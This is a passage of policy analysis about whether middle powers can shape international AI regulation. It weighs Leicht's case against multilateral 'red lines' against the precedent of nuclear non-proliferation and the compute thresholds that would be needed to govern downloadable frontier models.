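- The UN cannot act against the wishes of a major power. A 2025 campaign for international "red lines" for AI impressed its supporters, but Leicht suspects that most powerful decision-makers have never heard of it.
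- Coalitions would fall apart. He calls the Conjecture and ControlAI plan "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps", and each member would gain by making a separate deal with Washington.
- The attempt does damage. American opponents of regulation can present safety as a foreign import, and local advocates lose influence if their own government thinks they put a global mission above the national interest.

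He would rather have safety advocates help these countries defend themselves against misuse, protect workers' incomes and plan for AI's effect on the balance of power. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) make the related argument that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

Leicht's argument largely holds for middle-income countries. They have no chokepoint comparable to ASML's, and the American trade deals with Indonesia and Malaysia show how quickly Washington objects to much milder digital rules. The argument also fits their priorities, since defences against fraud and cyberattacks appeal to ministries with little interest in superintelligence.

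Leicht dismisses multilateral work more firmly than the evidence supports. Ireland, a small power without nuclear weapons, proposed an agreement against their spread at the UN in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously backed the idea in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty only when both wanted it, but by then other countries had accepted the principle. Leicht acknowledges that middle powers might influence AI development again if they first became stronger. A country that already keeps a register of its chips would also be easier to bring into a treaty between the United States and China.

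### If dangerous abilities spread

Stanford FSI describes one way national interests might converge. If models that can disable a power grid or a payment system became widely available, attacks could come from anywhere. Governments such as Indonesia's or Brazil's would then have their own reason to care about controls and would no longer see severe risk as a foreign concern. Their banks and hospitals would ask for protection, much as fraud victims do now.

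The argument is plausible because governments have mostly acted on harms that their own citizens could see. But the spread of dangerous models that gave governments a motive to agree would also make an agreement harder to reach, because more countries would have to join and some of the models would already be on private computers. Kimi K3, which came close to Fable 5's score in July, is already free to download.

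Limits on training would not affect models that people had already downloaded. Running one of the largest of these takes only about 40 H100s, compared with 32,000 for a training run at the 10²⁶ threshold. Of the size limits discussed here, only the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips is low enough to cover a cluster that small, and inspectors would have to look for such clusters in every country that has a few racks of servers.
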